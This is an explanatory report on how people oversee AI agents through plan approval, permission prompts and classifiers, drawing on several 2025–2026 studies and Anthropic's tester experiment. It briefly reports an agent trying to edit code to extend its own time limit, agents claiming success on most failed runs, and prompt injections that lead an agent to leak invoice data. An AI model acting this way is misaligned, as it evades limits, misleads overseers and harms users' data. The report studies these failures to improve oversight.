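# Human oversight of AI agents in practice: too much to read, too many roles, and interfaces that do not help

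## What a person overseeing an AI agent is asked to do

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model and tools such as a web browser, a command line or a file system to pursue a user's goal over many steps. An agent can look up a price, fill in an order form and pay, whereas a chatbot only replies to questions. Programmers use agents to write and run code, and other people use them to search the web, compile reports or sort their mail. Agents make mistakes, some of which nobody can undo, so their makers, the employers who adopt them and lawmakers rely on a person to catch the mistakes in time. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The person who does this is called the overseer, and is usually the one who gave the agent its task. Engineers use the term "human in the loop" when a person must approve, correct or check an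 automated system's work at set points.

### From a goal to an answer

An agent runs in a short cycle. The language model infers a next step, the surrounding software carries it out with a tool, and the result comes back as text or a screenshot, from which the model infers the following step. A single action, such as clicking a button or running a command, is a tool call. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write the system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the "harness", E is the environment in which the model's actions take effect, and U is the user or institution that delegates the authority to act. The harness is the software that holds the instructions, the list of available tools, the memory and the approval gates. An overseer deals almost entirely with the harness, because it determines which proposed actions run at once, which wait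 for approval, and what appears on the screen.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve employees of a large technology firm how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and planned to visit four times in a year. The participants worked with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong.

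The sum itself is easy. If A is the price of an adult day ticket, Y the price of a youth ticket and P the price of the passes, then

saving = 4 × (2A + Y) − P.

The two-year-old drops out, since the Seattle Aquarium's *Plan Your Visit* page says children of three and under enter free and the reduced youth price covers ages four to twelve. The prices that the letters stand for are harder to settle. Day tickets vary in price by date, and Washington residents have to tick a box to get their own prices. For P, the aquarium's *Membership* page lists a Family pass, the more obvious choice, at $249 a year and a Dual Plus pass at $199 for two adults and one free guest per visit. The published terms don't bar the five-year-old from being that guest, so the saving may be $50 larger than with the Family pass. Whoever answers the question has to settle all of this, and an agent's software settles most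 of it without asking.

### Where the person can step in

Before the run starts, the overseer can change nearly everything, using a settings page and an empty text box. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, call this work steering and divide it into configuration and guidance. Configuration sets boundaries, such as which folders and outside services the agent may reach, how many tool calls it may make, and which actions need approval. Guidance supplies context. For example, a parent might tell the agent to use only the aquarium's own website, assume weekend visits and look for resident prices. Both configuration and guidance work only for problems the overseer anticipates.

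Next, the agent shows the user its plan, a list of the steps it intends to take, before it starts work. In *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a component called the Orchestrator checks whether the request is clear, asks the user a question if it is not, and then drafts the steps in ordinary language. For the aquarium, the steps might be to find the pass prices, find the ticket prices, work out the cost of four visits and compare. The user can edit the list directly or type a correction, and nothing runs until the user presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept". The plan contains no prices yet, so the user can check only the intended steps.

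During the run, the user may see a permission prompt, which asks them to allow or refuse one tool call. The aquarium question might not trigger any, because reading a price list changes nothing. If the parent had told the agent to buy the pass, Magentic-UI would hold the purchase until the parent approved it, which is right because the aquarium does not refund memberships. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats review after the fact as insufficient when an action is irreversible and its outcome could leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Oversight of such an action therefore depends on a check before it runs.

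The overseer can also watch live. Magentic-UI shows a running text description of each action beside the agent's browser, and it folds the actions away once a step of the plan is complete. The user can pause the run, type a correction or take over the browser. One participant in the aquarium study happened to be watching when the agent treated the family as non-residents, and would otherwise have missed it. But eight of the twelve participants wanted to leave the slow system running while they did something else, and the developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents work. The agent can ask the user a question, but Mozannar and colleagues set theirs to interrupt as little as possible, and only after its other components had failed. They concede that they had no measure of when an interruption is worth making and chose the setting by trying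 the system out.

After the agent finishes, the overseer audits its work. They have the final answer, in this example a dollar figure with some explanation, and the trace, which is a record of the run that includes reasoning text, tool calls, results, screenshots and summaries. They can open each step, ask follow-up questions, correct the result or run the task again. This is enough to fix an estimate of savings, but not to undo a payment the agent has already made. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* discussed reviewing finished work more than any other form of oversight.

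Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, fit these moments into an older scheme by Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise automated machinery. Sheridan gave the supervisor five functions: plan the task, teach it to the machine, monitor, intervene, and learn for next time. Planning and teaching come before an agent's run, monitoring and intervening happen during it, and learning comes after. Delegation was meant to save the person work during the run. Baum and colleagues imagine a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she reviews every action, she is again making decisions one by one and gains nothing by delegating. But if she only looks at overall patterns from time to time, she may learn of a harm only after it is done.

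They propose doing more of the work before the agent starts, by writing down rules, values and the conditions under which it must hand control back. This is sensible as a complement to live checks, which is how they present it. But written rules can't cover everything, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that many of an agent's assumptions arise at points nobody can predict while planning. In the aquarium question, a parent would have to read the website first to know that the rules should cover the residency box and the Dual Plus pass.

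### The gap between the goal and the work

The overseer supervises what Passi and Singh call the "goal-plan-execution gap", the difference between what a user asks an agent to do and what the agent does. The gap can arise when the goal is turned into a plan or when the plan is turned into action. They trace it to users delegating discretion over how to reach a goal as well as the action itself, whereas someone who starts a dishwasher delegates only an action.

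In the aquarium task, the gap can appear in the plan if "annual passes for my family" becomes a step to look up the Family pass. It can also appear during execution, because Magentic-UI often used an estimate and carried on when it could not find the youth price. If the estimate is $5 too low, the ticket total for four visits is $20 too low, but the final figure looks just as exact as a correct one.

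Passi and Singh give the example of The AI Scientist, a system the company Sakana AI built in 2024 to automate research. Its testers limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments ran over, the testers wanted the system to make them faster, but it tried to edit the code to extend the limit. The goal was sound and the run could still produce a result, so only someone who examined the steps would learn that the system had tried to get around the limit.

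For a person to manage this gap, Passi and Singh argue, four conditions have to hold.

- Knowledge: the person understands what the system can and cannot do and how it tends to fail. The parent knows that agents sometimes fill in a missing number.
- Observation: the person can see and interpret the intermediate steps, the assumptions and the sources as well as the answer. The parent can tell where the youth price came from.
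- Control: the person can direct the work, by restricting tools and data, requiring confirmation or forbidding a course of action. The parent can rule out estimates.
- Intervention: the person can pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the agent before an error spreads.

Intervention depends on the other three. Suppose the parent watches the whole run, ready to press the pause button. The ticket page loads, the browser scrolls, some text about prices appears and the next step begins. This can look much the same whether the software found the youth price or made it up. Unless the parent knows that this price is the part most likely to be wrong, or the display marks it as an estimate, they have no reason to pause now rather than ten seconds later. Pausing at random would stop good steps as often as bad ones, and pausing at every step would amount to doing the research by hand.

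Yet vendors tend to advertise the user's ability to intervene. OpenAI's announcement of its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, which Passi and Singh quote, assured users that "you're always in control" and that "you can easily interrupt, take over the browser, or stop tasks at any point". These are all ways to intervene, and none helps the user find out that something has gone wrong. Zhu and Cai caution researchers not to take an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Passi and Singh report that builders of the systems they observed put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

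Their four conditions come from earlier research on oversight and from fieldwork, much of it in one computational biology laboratory. The researchers did not run an experiment that tested each condition separately by counting the errors people caught. The claim that intervention needs the other three conditions rests mainly on its logic, which is hard to fault. How much of each condition is enough is still unknown.

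### Why an agent is harder to check than an answer

People have been checking automated systems for decades. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, compares AI agents with two earlier kinds of system. A conventional predictive model produces one output, such as a risk score, and the overseer's main job is to judge whether it is correct. That was never simple, because the techniques that made predictions more accurate also made them harder to explain. A chatbot produces open-ended text, which often has no single right answer to compare it with and may state invented facts confidently. Still, the user can read all of it, and nothing happens in the world until the user acts on it.

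A person overseeing an AI agent has to judge the whole chain of steps behind its answer, each of which feeds the next. If each of twenty steps had a 98 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole run would be right only about two times in three. An agent can give a correct answer and still have deleted a file or leaked a document along the way. Mitchell and colleagues also point to "tool hallucination", in which the model invokes a tool that does not exist, uses a real one with the wrong settings or misreports what it returned. All of this arrives faster than anyone can read it. The overseer cannot rely on the agent's own account either, because the reasoning text it displays may not match what drove its actions.

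Three terms from the study of automation apply to people who oversee AI agents. Situation awareness means knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what it will probably do next. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion despite reasons to doubt it. Overreliance is accepting a system's output or action when it is wrong.

The terms overlap, but the differences matter for fixing the problem. A parent who never learns that the youth price is an estimate lacks situation awareness and will overrely on the answer without any bias. Better information might have helped that parent, but one participant in the aquarium study already had the relevant information and trusted the agent anyway. The participant noticed that the agent was not on the official website, remarked that this rather defeated the point, and then said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

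Passi and Singh argue that an agent that is usually right can be harder to oversee than an erratic one, because people grow complacent and its rare failures are harder to spot.

### Volume, roles and interface

Mitchell and colleagues list several reasons why oversight of agents fails in practice. Some concern human thinking in general, such as the mental effort that oversight takes and the biases just described. Three others concern how designers and employers have set up the overseer's job, so they can be changed.

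A person overseeing an agent has too much to read: its reasoning text, the tools it chooses, the details it passes to each tool, its changing plans and its output. This material is dense and spread over several parts of the system, and some of it changes or disappears while they are reading. The person may be unable to find the answer even to a simple question, such as why the agent changed course.

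The same person also has too many roles. While trying to get their task done, users have to grant permissions, judge whether the agent's choices are accurate, assess whether its steps are safe and foresee the consequences. The parent who wanted a quick figure for the aquarium took on all of these duties by typing the question. Mitchell and colleagues add that the stream of requests leads to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they answer more of them.

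Finally, the interface gives little help. Mitchell and colleagues credit vendors with recognising that oversight needs thoughtful design, but they find that the vendors' guidance overlooks what users need and how they behave over a long session. Developers build agents that display their own processing, but users have to work out which parts matter. The paper draws on existing research rather than a new experiment, and Passi co-wrote both it and *The Oversight Fallacy*, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In the Microsoft study, several of the people who built Magentic-UI also ran the tests. They concluded that describing and summarising an agent's steps, as their own system did, does not give users enough to verify the agent's work.

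## Approving a multi-step plan before it runs

The plan is the first thing an agent shows its user, and the shortest to read. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* identifies four kinds of oversight from interviews with seventeen experienced software developers: working on the plan, setting limits in advance, watching the agent live and reviewing what it has finished. Correcting the plan takes only a few typed words, and the agent has not yet done anything that needs undoing. Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested how much people gain from being able to make such corrections.

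### What the user approves

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), the agent writes its plan as a numbered outline with up to three levels. Each top-level step gives an action, such as setting an alarm, and the lines beneath it give details such as the time and days. When the plan runs, the model turns each top-level step into a single tool call, using the details beneath it.

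Participants could rewrite any line, add a step, delete a step along with everything beneath it, or split one step into two. Splitting mattered because the agent performed only one action per top-level step, so it could miss one if a step contained two. A tutorial explained this rule to participants. Anyone who edits such a plan needs to know how the software will turn it into actions, as well as what they want done.

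How much a user permits by approving a plan depends on the software. In one version of He and colleagues' system, the agent then carried out every step without asking again, including a simulated payment of 12,000 dollars. In another version, the user also had to press "Proceed" on each tool call or correct it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the check to the action. Low-risk browsing may need only a log and a check afterwards, while high-impact actions generally call for a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval.

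Even a careful approval covers less than it seems to. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* attributes the problem to a mismatch between how users say what they want, in ordinary language, and how the software defines what an agent may do, one operation at a time. In its example, an entrepreneur authorised an agent from the coding company Replit to build a database, and the agent then made a series of smaller decisions, each plausible on its own. Likewise, a parent who approves the step "find the ticket prices" has approved a purpose but not any particular website, search term or reading of a price table, because the agent has not chosen any yet.

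### When the agent has to change the plan

Suppose the aquarium's ticket page fails to load. The agent might take the prices from a travel blog without changing the plan on the screen, since this still fits the approved wording, "find the ticket prices". It might rewrite the remaining steps and carry on. Or it might stop, show the new steps and wait for a second approval. The user gets to decide on the plan the agent will follow only if the agent stops.

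Web pages fail often, so an agent that had to stop after every change to its plan would keep asking the user for new decisions. A sensible threshold would depend on what has changed. The agent would not need to ask before using a different page on the same website, but it would before using a new source for the main figure or a new tool that can spend money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes similar criteria for human checkpoints in general, based on the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action.

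The second plan is also harder for the user to judge than the first. By then they have probably turned to something else, and they have to work out which steps the agent has finished and whether the change affects those steps.

Software can do part of this job. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes a monitor for agents that repair computer programs. The monitor detects departures from the expected order of work, such as writing a fix before finding the fault or skipping the test afterwards. It discards the out-of-order step and sends the agent a message to follow the intended workflow. It also interrupts agents that loop or get stuck. With these interventions, the agents took fewer steps and solved more problems. But the workflow was a general one for repairing software, and no user had approved it. Such a monitor could detect a skipped step, but it would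 be much harder for it to determine whether a travel blog is an acceptable substitute for the aquarium's own prices.

How users cope with a plan that changes after they have edited it is an open question. In He and colleagues' experiment, the plan stayed fixed once the user finished editing it, so nobody had to approve a later change.

### What shows in a plan

Reviewing a plan is good for catching mistakes about what the user wants. If the parent asked how much a pass would save and the last step reads "buy the Family pass", the user can see at a glance that the agent has the wrong goal. A missing constraint is harder to spot because the user has to notice something that isn't there. One of He and colleagues' tasks was a trip to Japan with hotels at no more than 10,000 yen a night. A plan that says "search for hotels in Tokyo" with no price limit looks complete until the user rereads the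 request. The user can also spot a bad source if the plan names it, such as a discount-ticket site instead of the aquarium's own page.

A person reviewing a plan can't see mistakes in carrying out the steps, because they haven't happened yet. In another task, the agent had to pay off part of a credit-card debt from a savings card with a sixteen-digit number. Even if the plan contains the right number, the tool call can contain a wrong one, because the model writes out the call afresh when it reaches that step. Wrong arguments, as programmers call the details passed to a tool, are among the tool errors that Mitchell and colleagues describe. The reviewer also can't see assumptions that the agent makes midway, such as the estimated youth price.

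A more detailed plan would reveal some of these problems, but it would take longer to read. The outlines from He and colleagues were already more than ten lines long for tasks as small as changing an alarm.

### Whether people notice the errors they could see

He et al. analysed the work of 248 paid participants from the website Prolific. Each person did six everyday tasks in a simulation, so no real money moved. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which was already old when the paper appeared in April 2025.

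The experiment had four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group could only watch, one could edit the plan, one could check and correct each tool call, and one could do both. Three of the six plans had a flaw. Everyone answered whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. The researchers counted this trust as calibrated if the person trusted a plan rated 5, the top rating, or distrusted a plan rated lower.

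The average calibrated trust score was 0.50, the score someone would get by trusting every plan. The table gives the results by task. The trust figures are for the group that could only watch, and are derived from its calibration scores.

| Task | Rating of the agent's plan (out of 5) | Trusted the plan | Correct result: only watched | Edited the plan | Checked each call | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
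| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Change an alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 87% | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Participants who could only watch trusted the flawed plans 86 percent of the time and the sound ones 87 percent. Across all four groups, the correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was 0.056, close to zero.

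The currency task is the clearest case. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both in one step, so the agent carried out only one. Anyone who remembered the tutorial could have noticed this and split the step. Yet only 10 to 13 percent of the people who could edit the plan ended up with a correct result.

For other plans, the measure counts reasonable trust as a mistake. The credit-card plan was rated 3, so trusting it counted as a mistake, but the agent got the right result from it 78 percent of the time when nobody intervened. The flaw in the currency plan was partly one of format, and someone who didn't care how the software divides up steps might reasonably think the plan was good. People were too trusting in this experiment, but by less than the average suggests.

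Editing improved the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.4, but it lowered the average quality of the plans, and all three plans that had started out perfect got worse. On the alarm task, people who edited the plan had significantly fewer correct results than people who could not. Participants used the delete button 394 times and the add button 183 times. They probably made plans worse by cutting lines that looked redundant but held details the agent needed, though the experiment did not test this directly. Involvement in planning also raised participants' reported mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

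For the Japan trip, the plan was correct and most people trusted it, which the researchers counted as good calibration. The run still failed 94 percent of the time in the group that only watched. At the second step the agent had to choose among suggested itineraries, and it tended to choose one that didn't match the request. Checking each tool call raised the success rate to 23 percent, but editing the plan did not raise it. Over the whole experiment, 1.8 percent of runs with low-quality plans gave a correct result, compared with 66.7 percent of runs with top-rated plans. Most of the failures with top-rated plans were on the Japan task.

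A current model would write fewer plans like the one for currency and probably choose better itineraries, so the success rates are out of date. The finding about trust is less likely to have changed, since it is about people. It may even matter more with a better model, because Passi and Singh expect users to become complacent when an agent is usually right.

### Fewer problems, but little help in fixing them

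In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) moved from a simulation to live websites, where they compared four oversight strategies with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how the user and the agent divided the work ("delegation structure") and how closely the user had to follow along ("engagement level"). At least two of the four relied on a plan.

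Agents took problematic actions less often with the plan-based strategies, but users' success in correcting such actions once they were visible did not improve as much. Across all four strategies, the choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more reliably than whether they corrected them. Users rated no strategy best on every measure. Their ratings differed most clearly on trust, and those differences varied with the context.

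The participants' accounts suggest why. Whether people intervened depended partly on the controls they had and partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement. A plan can settle the goal and rule out some bad routes, but it doesn't show the user which of dozens of clicks to stop during the run.

Forty-eight people is a small sample for comparing four strategies. A strategy that prevents most bad actions also leaves few to correct, so a real improvement in correction would be hard to detect. The result on prevention is more reliable. It also goes further than the finding of He and colleagues, whose participants gained no overall benefit from editing plans. The experiments used different tasks, agents and ways of working with a plan, so it is hard to say which of these explains the different results.

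### Making people think before they accept

One possible remedy for easy trust is to make acceptance harder. A cognitive forcing function interrupts a person and requires some particular thinking before they can go on. Examples include aviation checklists and the "diagnostic time-out", in which a doctor pauses to reconsider before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested the idea on people making decisions with AI advice. Forcing functions reduced overreliance compared with simply explaining the advice, but people tended to perform better with the systems they trusted and liked less. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

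Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, applied the idea to plans. In July and August 2025, 214 people from Prolific did five writing tasks, such as analysing reviews of a productivity app or tidying up the minutes of a city council. For each task they saw a plan and a finished draft, both of which the researchers prepared with GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, including any error. Participants rated how ready the work was, went through a forcing function, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. A control group pressed "Proceed" instead of going through a forcing function.

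In one of the two forcing functions, "Assumptions", participants picked a step and worked out what the AI might have assumed to include it, either from multiple-choice options or in their own words. In the other, "WhatIf", they picked the most critical step and thought through what would happen if it failed or changed. Another group did both exercises, one after the other.

People in the Assumptions group accepted faulty work least often and people in the WhatIf group most often, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008). Ghosh and colleagues conclude that Assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. But a designer would mainly want to know whether the exercise is better than none, and overreliance in the Assumptions group was not significantly different from that in the control group. Doing both exercises had no significant advantage over the control either.

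A second analysis by Ghosh and colleagues makes the result less clear. In a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants and between tasks, the Assumptions group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group (odds ratio 0.45). Taken at face value, this would mean that the exercise made feedback less accurate.

A simpler explanation may be that the researchers accidentally coded inaccurate feedback as the outcome. That would explain why the model puts the four groups in exactly the reverse order of the raw accuracy figures, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the two orders as consistent. It would also explain why the model gives higher accuracy for the tasks with planted errors, where the raw figures show lower accuracy. If the outcome was miscoded this way, the model would favour Assumptions over the control. This is only a guess from the published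 numbers, and the advantage over a plain "Proceed" button remains unproven until someone checks the coding.

The extra effort seems to have been small, since the mental load that participants reported did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants found WhatIf more helpful than Assumptions, even though WhatIf did worse, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably pick WhatIf. Assumptions also depends on the AI, because GPT-4o wrote the multiple-choice options for its questions. If GPT-4o left out an assumption, it would come up only if a participant thought of it on their own.

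The experiment does not quite test approval before a run, because participants already had the finished draft and the researchers deliberately left out errors that arise when an agent carries out a sound plan badly. It is better evidence on how people spot faults in a plan than on whether spotting them makes an agent's later actions safer.

### One decision with context, or unearned confidence

Plan approval lets the user make one decision with the whole task in view. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, approving every action is impossible once agents carry out long chains of them. A request halfway through the run to click on a ticket page also gives the user much less to judge by. Chen and colleagues' finding on prevention supports this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite research on three systems, including Magentic-UI, in which a person and an agent together did better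 than the agent alone. However, Magentic-UI also lets the user step in during the run, so its result cannot be credited to plan approval alone.

However, a tidy plan may make people confident about a run they have not seen. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, people's tendency to agree more readily with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own view. With plan approval, people nearly always see the agent's version first. Some developers then treat the plan as an accurate picture of the work itself. A study by He and colleagues suggests that plausible plans misled participants in this way.

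Their experiment cannot show that the plans caused the trust, because every group saw a plan. People who typed in a request and received only a result might have trusted the agent just as much. Neither He and colleagues nor Ghosh and colleagues included a group without a plan to test this. He and colleagues did show that people's trust differed little between good plans and bad ones, which is a weaker finding but still a problem for anyone who relies on plan approval.

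Plan approval is therefore worth keeping as a check on goals, constraints and sources, but it does not justify relaxing any later check. Users also cannot count on the agent to report that a run has failed. In tests for *CURA* (2026), a paper on alarms for agents that operate a computer, 90 percent of failed runs ended with a claim of success. Zhu and Cai observe that a person approving a plan sees different information from a person confirming a transaction. A parent who has approved the step "buy the Dual Plus pass" still needs to see the amount and the payee before the agent pays.

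## Answering permission prompts while the agent works

Before an agent pays for the aquarium pass, a permission prompt can show the parent the amount and the payee. This may be the only prompt in the task, and it concerns something the parent understands. A programmer whose agent edits files and runs commands may answer dozens in an afternoon. Most of researchers' measurements of permission prompts come from programming, and the largest figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

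### How a prompt arises

When the model proposes a tool call, such as a command to delete a folder, the harness checks the call against a list of rules. It runs the call immediately if a rule allows it and blocks the call if a rule forbids it. If no rule covers the call, the harness pauses the run and shows the call to the user, who can typically allow it once, allow it and stop further prompts about similar calls, or refuse it.

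Claude Code asks by default before it runs a command or modifies a file, according to Anthropic's engineering account *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). It never asks before reading files or searching text, because these actions change nothing. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agents in use in April 2026 and found that 15 relied on approval during the run. In their example, a programmer's request to reorganise the login code can trigger dozens of prompts, since each file the agent writes, command it runs and outside service it calls may need its own approval.

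Refusing a permission prompt blocks only that tool call. The model receives the refusal as text and may find another way to do the same thing. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. They recommend that tools let users rule out an entire approach as well as a single action.

### What a prompt leaves out

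Prompts usually show the command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and counts 31 in which an uninformative prompt played a part. Some of the commands were long and hard to interpret, but short ones can be just as unclear. "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation step, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code setup.py contains.

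Sometimes even a full description of the action isn't enough for the user to spot a problem, because the harm depends on an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to use the tool, and the file name is unremarkable. To see the problem, the user would have to know what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

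### Rules that remove later prompts

Users can reduce the number of prompts with allow-rules. In Claude Code, the rule "Bash(python:*)" permits any shell command that starts with "python". Although this rule seems to cover only one programming language, it permits nearly everything, because a Python program can delete files, send data over the internet or start other programs. Choosing "don't ask again" on a prompt also removes later prompts of the same kind, and a bypass mode turns off all prompts.

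Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and that no system they examined had a principled way of narrowing it again. A user may click "always allow" for a harmless command, but the permission also covers later commands they have not seen.

Many people seem to use "Always Allow" mainly to make the prompts go away. Before the usability study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of the 16 participants said they used it simply to dismiss prompts, and three said they read prompts carefully. In 80 of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the agent's actions had been approved automatically. Some of these users knowingly accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

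Usage figures in Anthropic's August announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest that such habits are widespread. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had at some time used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

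Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule had in effect allowed everything, and in the second, about half had. Either way, a large group of users had given up most of the protection that prompts offer, and many of them still saw prompts for other actions.

Practitioners sound more careful than this in interviews. They told Salerno and colleagues that they weighed how risky an action was, how much it could affect, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running. They were wary of sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. But how closely they checked also depended on time pressure and how much they trusted the agent. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against software that treats repeated approvals as a stable preference,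 because the user may just have been tired of answering.

### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March account, and 97 percent according to its August account. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code showed them but only 3 percent of individual requests.

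A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive. If 97 of every 100 prompts are for harmless commands, an attentive user will approve 97 of them, and Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The comparison with plans shows that these users don't click "yes" on everything, but it doesn't prove inattention either. People reject plans for many reasons, such as having thought of a better approach, while a command to run the tests gives them little to disagree with. The gap between 39 and 3 percent could come from fatigue, from having little to object to, or from both.

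The way to find out is to put a command that someone ought to refuse among the ordinary ones and see what they do.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic reported an experiment of this kind in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

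Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through its classifier, a model that checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89 percent). It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
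|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The right-hand column of counts shows that the testers rarely caught what the classifier missed. They refused only six of the 116 commands that got past it, about 5 percent. If these testers had reviewed the commands the classifier let through, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

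Testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in people who oversee agents. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare testers who saw it early with other testers who saw it late. That comparison is fair if the timing was random. But if slower, more careful testers were less likely to reach 50 prompts, the late group contained more people who clicked through quickly, which would explain part of the decline. Anthropic did not report how it chose the timing or how many testers were in each group.

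### How far to trust the result

Anthropic published the experiment to support a change to its own product. It announced that from August 14, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would use the classifier by default instead of asking the user, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. Anthropic could choose both the commands and the measure of success, and it called the commands clearly dangerous but did not list them. If they resembled the commands it had built the classifier to block, 89 percent overstates how well the classifier would do on others. This objection applies less to the testers' 13.6 percent, because people should find clearly dangerous commands easier to recognise than subtle ones.

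The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose customer database is at stake might read more carefully, in which case 13.6 percent is too low for ordinary work. But people who know that someone is evaluating them often take extra care, and a developer with a deadline has reasons to hurry that a paid tester does not. The experiment shows that people can miss most of the dangerous commands they are shown, but an employer couldn't apply its rate to their own staff.

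Anthropic also has data from people's own projects. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Of those with the classifier, 2.4 percent did. Users chose which mode to work in, perhaps according to the task, so the difference may not be due to the mode. But the data do show that manual approval fails to stop some serious actions in ordinary work too.

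The result's main limitation is that Anthropic did not report the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless commands that testers refused. Perhaps 143 testers recognised the danger, or perhaps testers refused about one prompt in seven regardless of what was on the screen and none recognised it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the problem with a memory test. Someone who sees 25 faces, is later shown the same 25 and says they recognise every one gets a perfect score, but so would a person with no memory who always says yes. The test also needs new faces to tell the two apart. Anthropic's experiment is therefore good evidence that most dangerous commands got through, but only weak evidence of how well testers could tell them from harmless ones. The same objection applies to the classifier's 89 percent, though Anthropic had published a false-alarm rate for an earlier version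 on other data.

Simon Willison, a programmer outside Anthropic, accepted the main conclusion in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He wrote that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them behave safely. He also noted that the classifier would still have let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through. He wanted more independent confirmation, particularly of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. His example is a software package whose instructions say to download some model files before running the tests, but the download program also steals data. A person asked to approve that download would probably take it for an ordinary step too.

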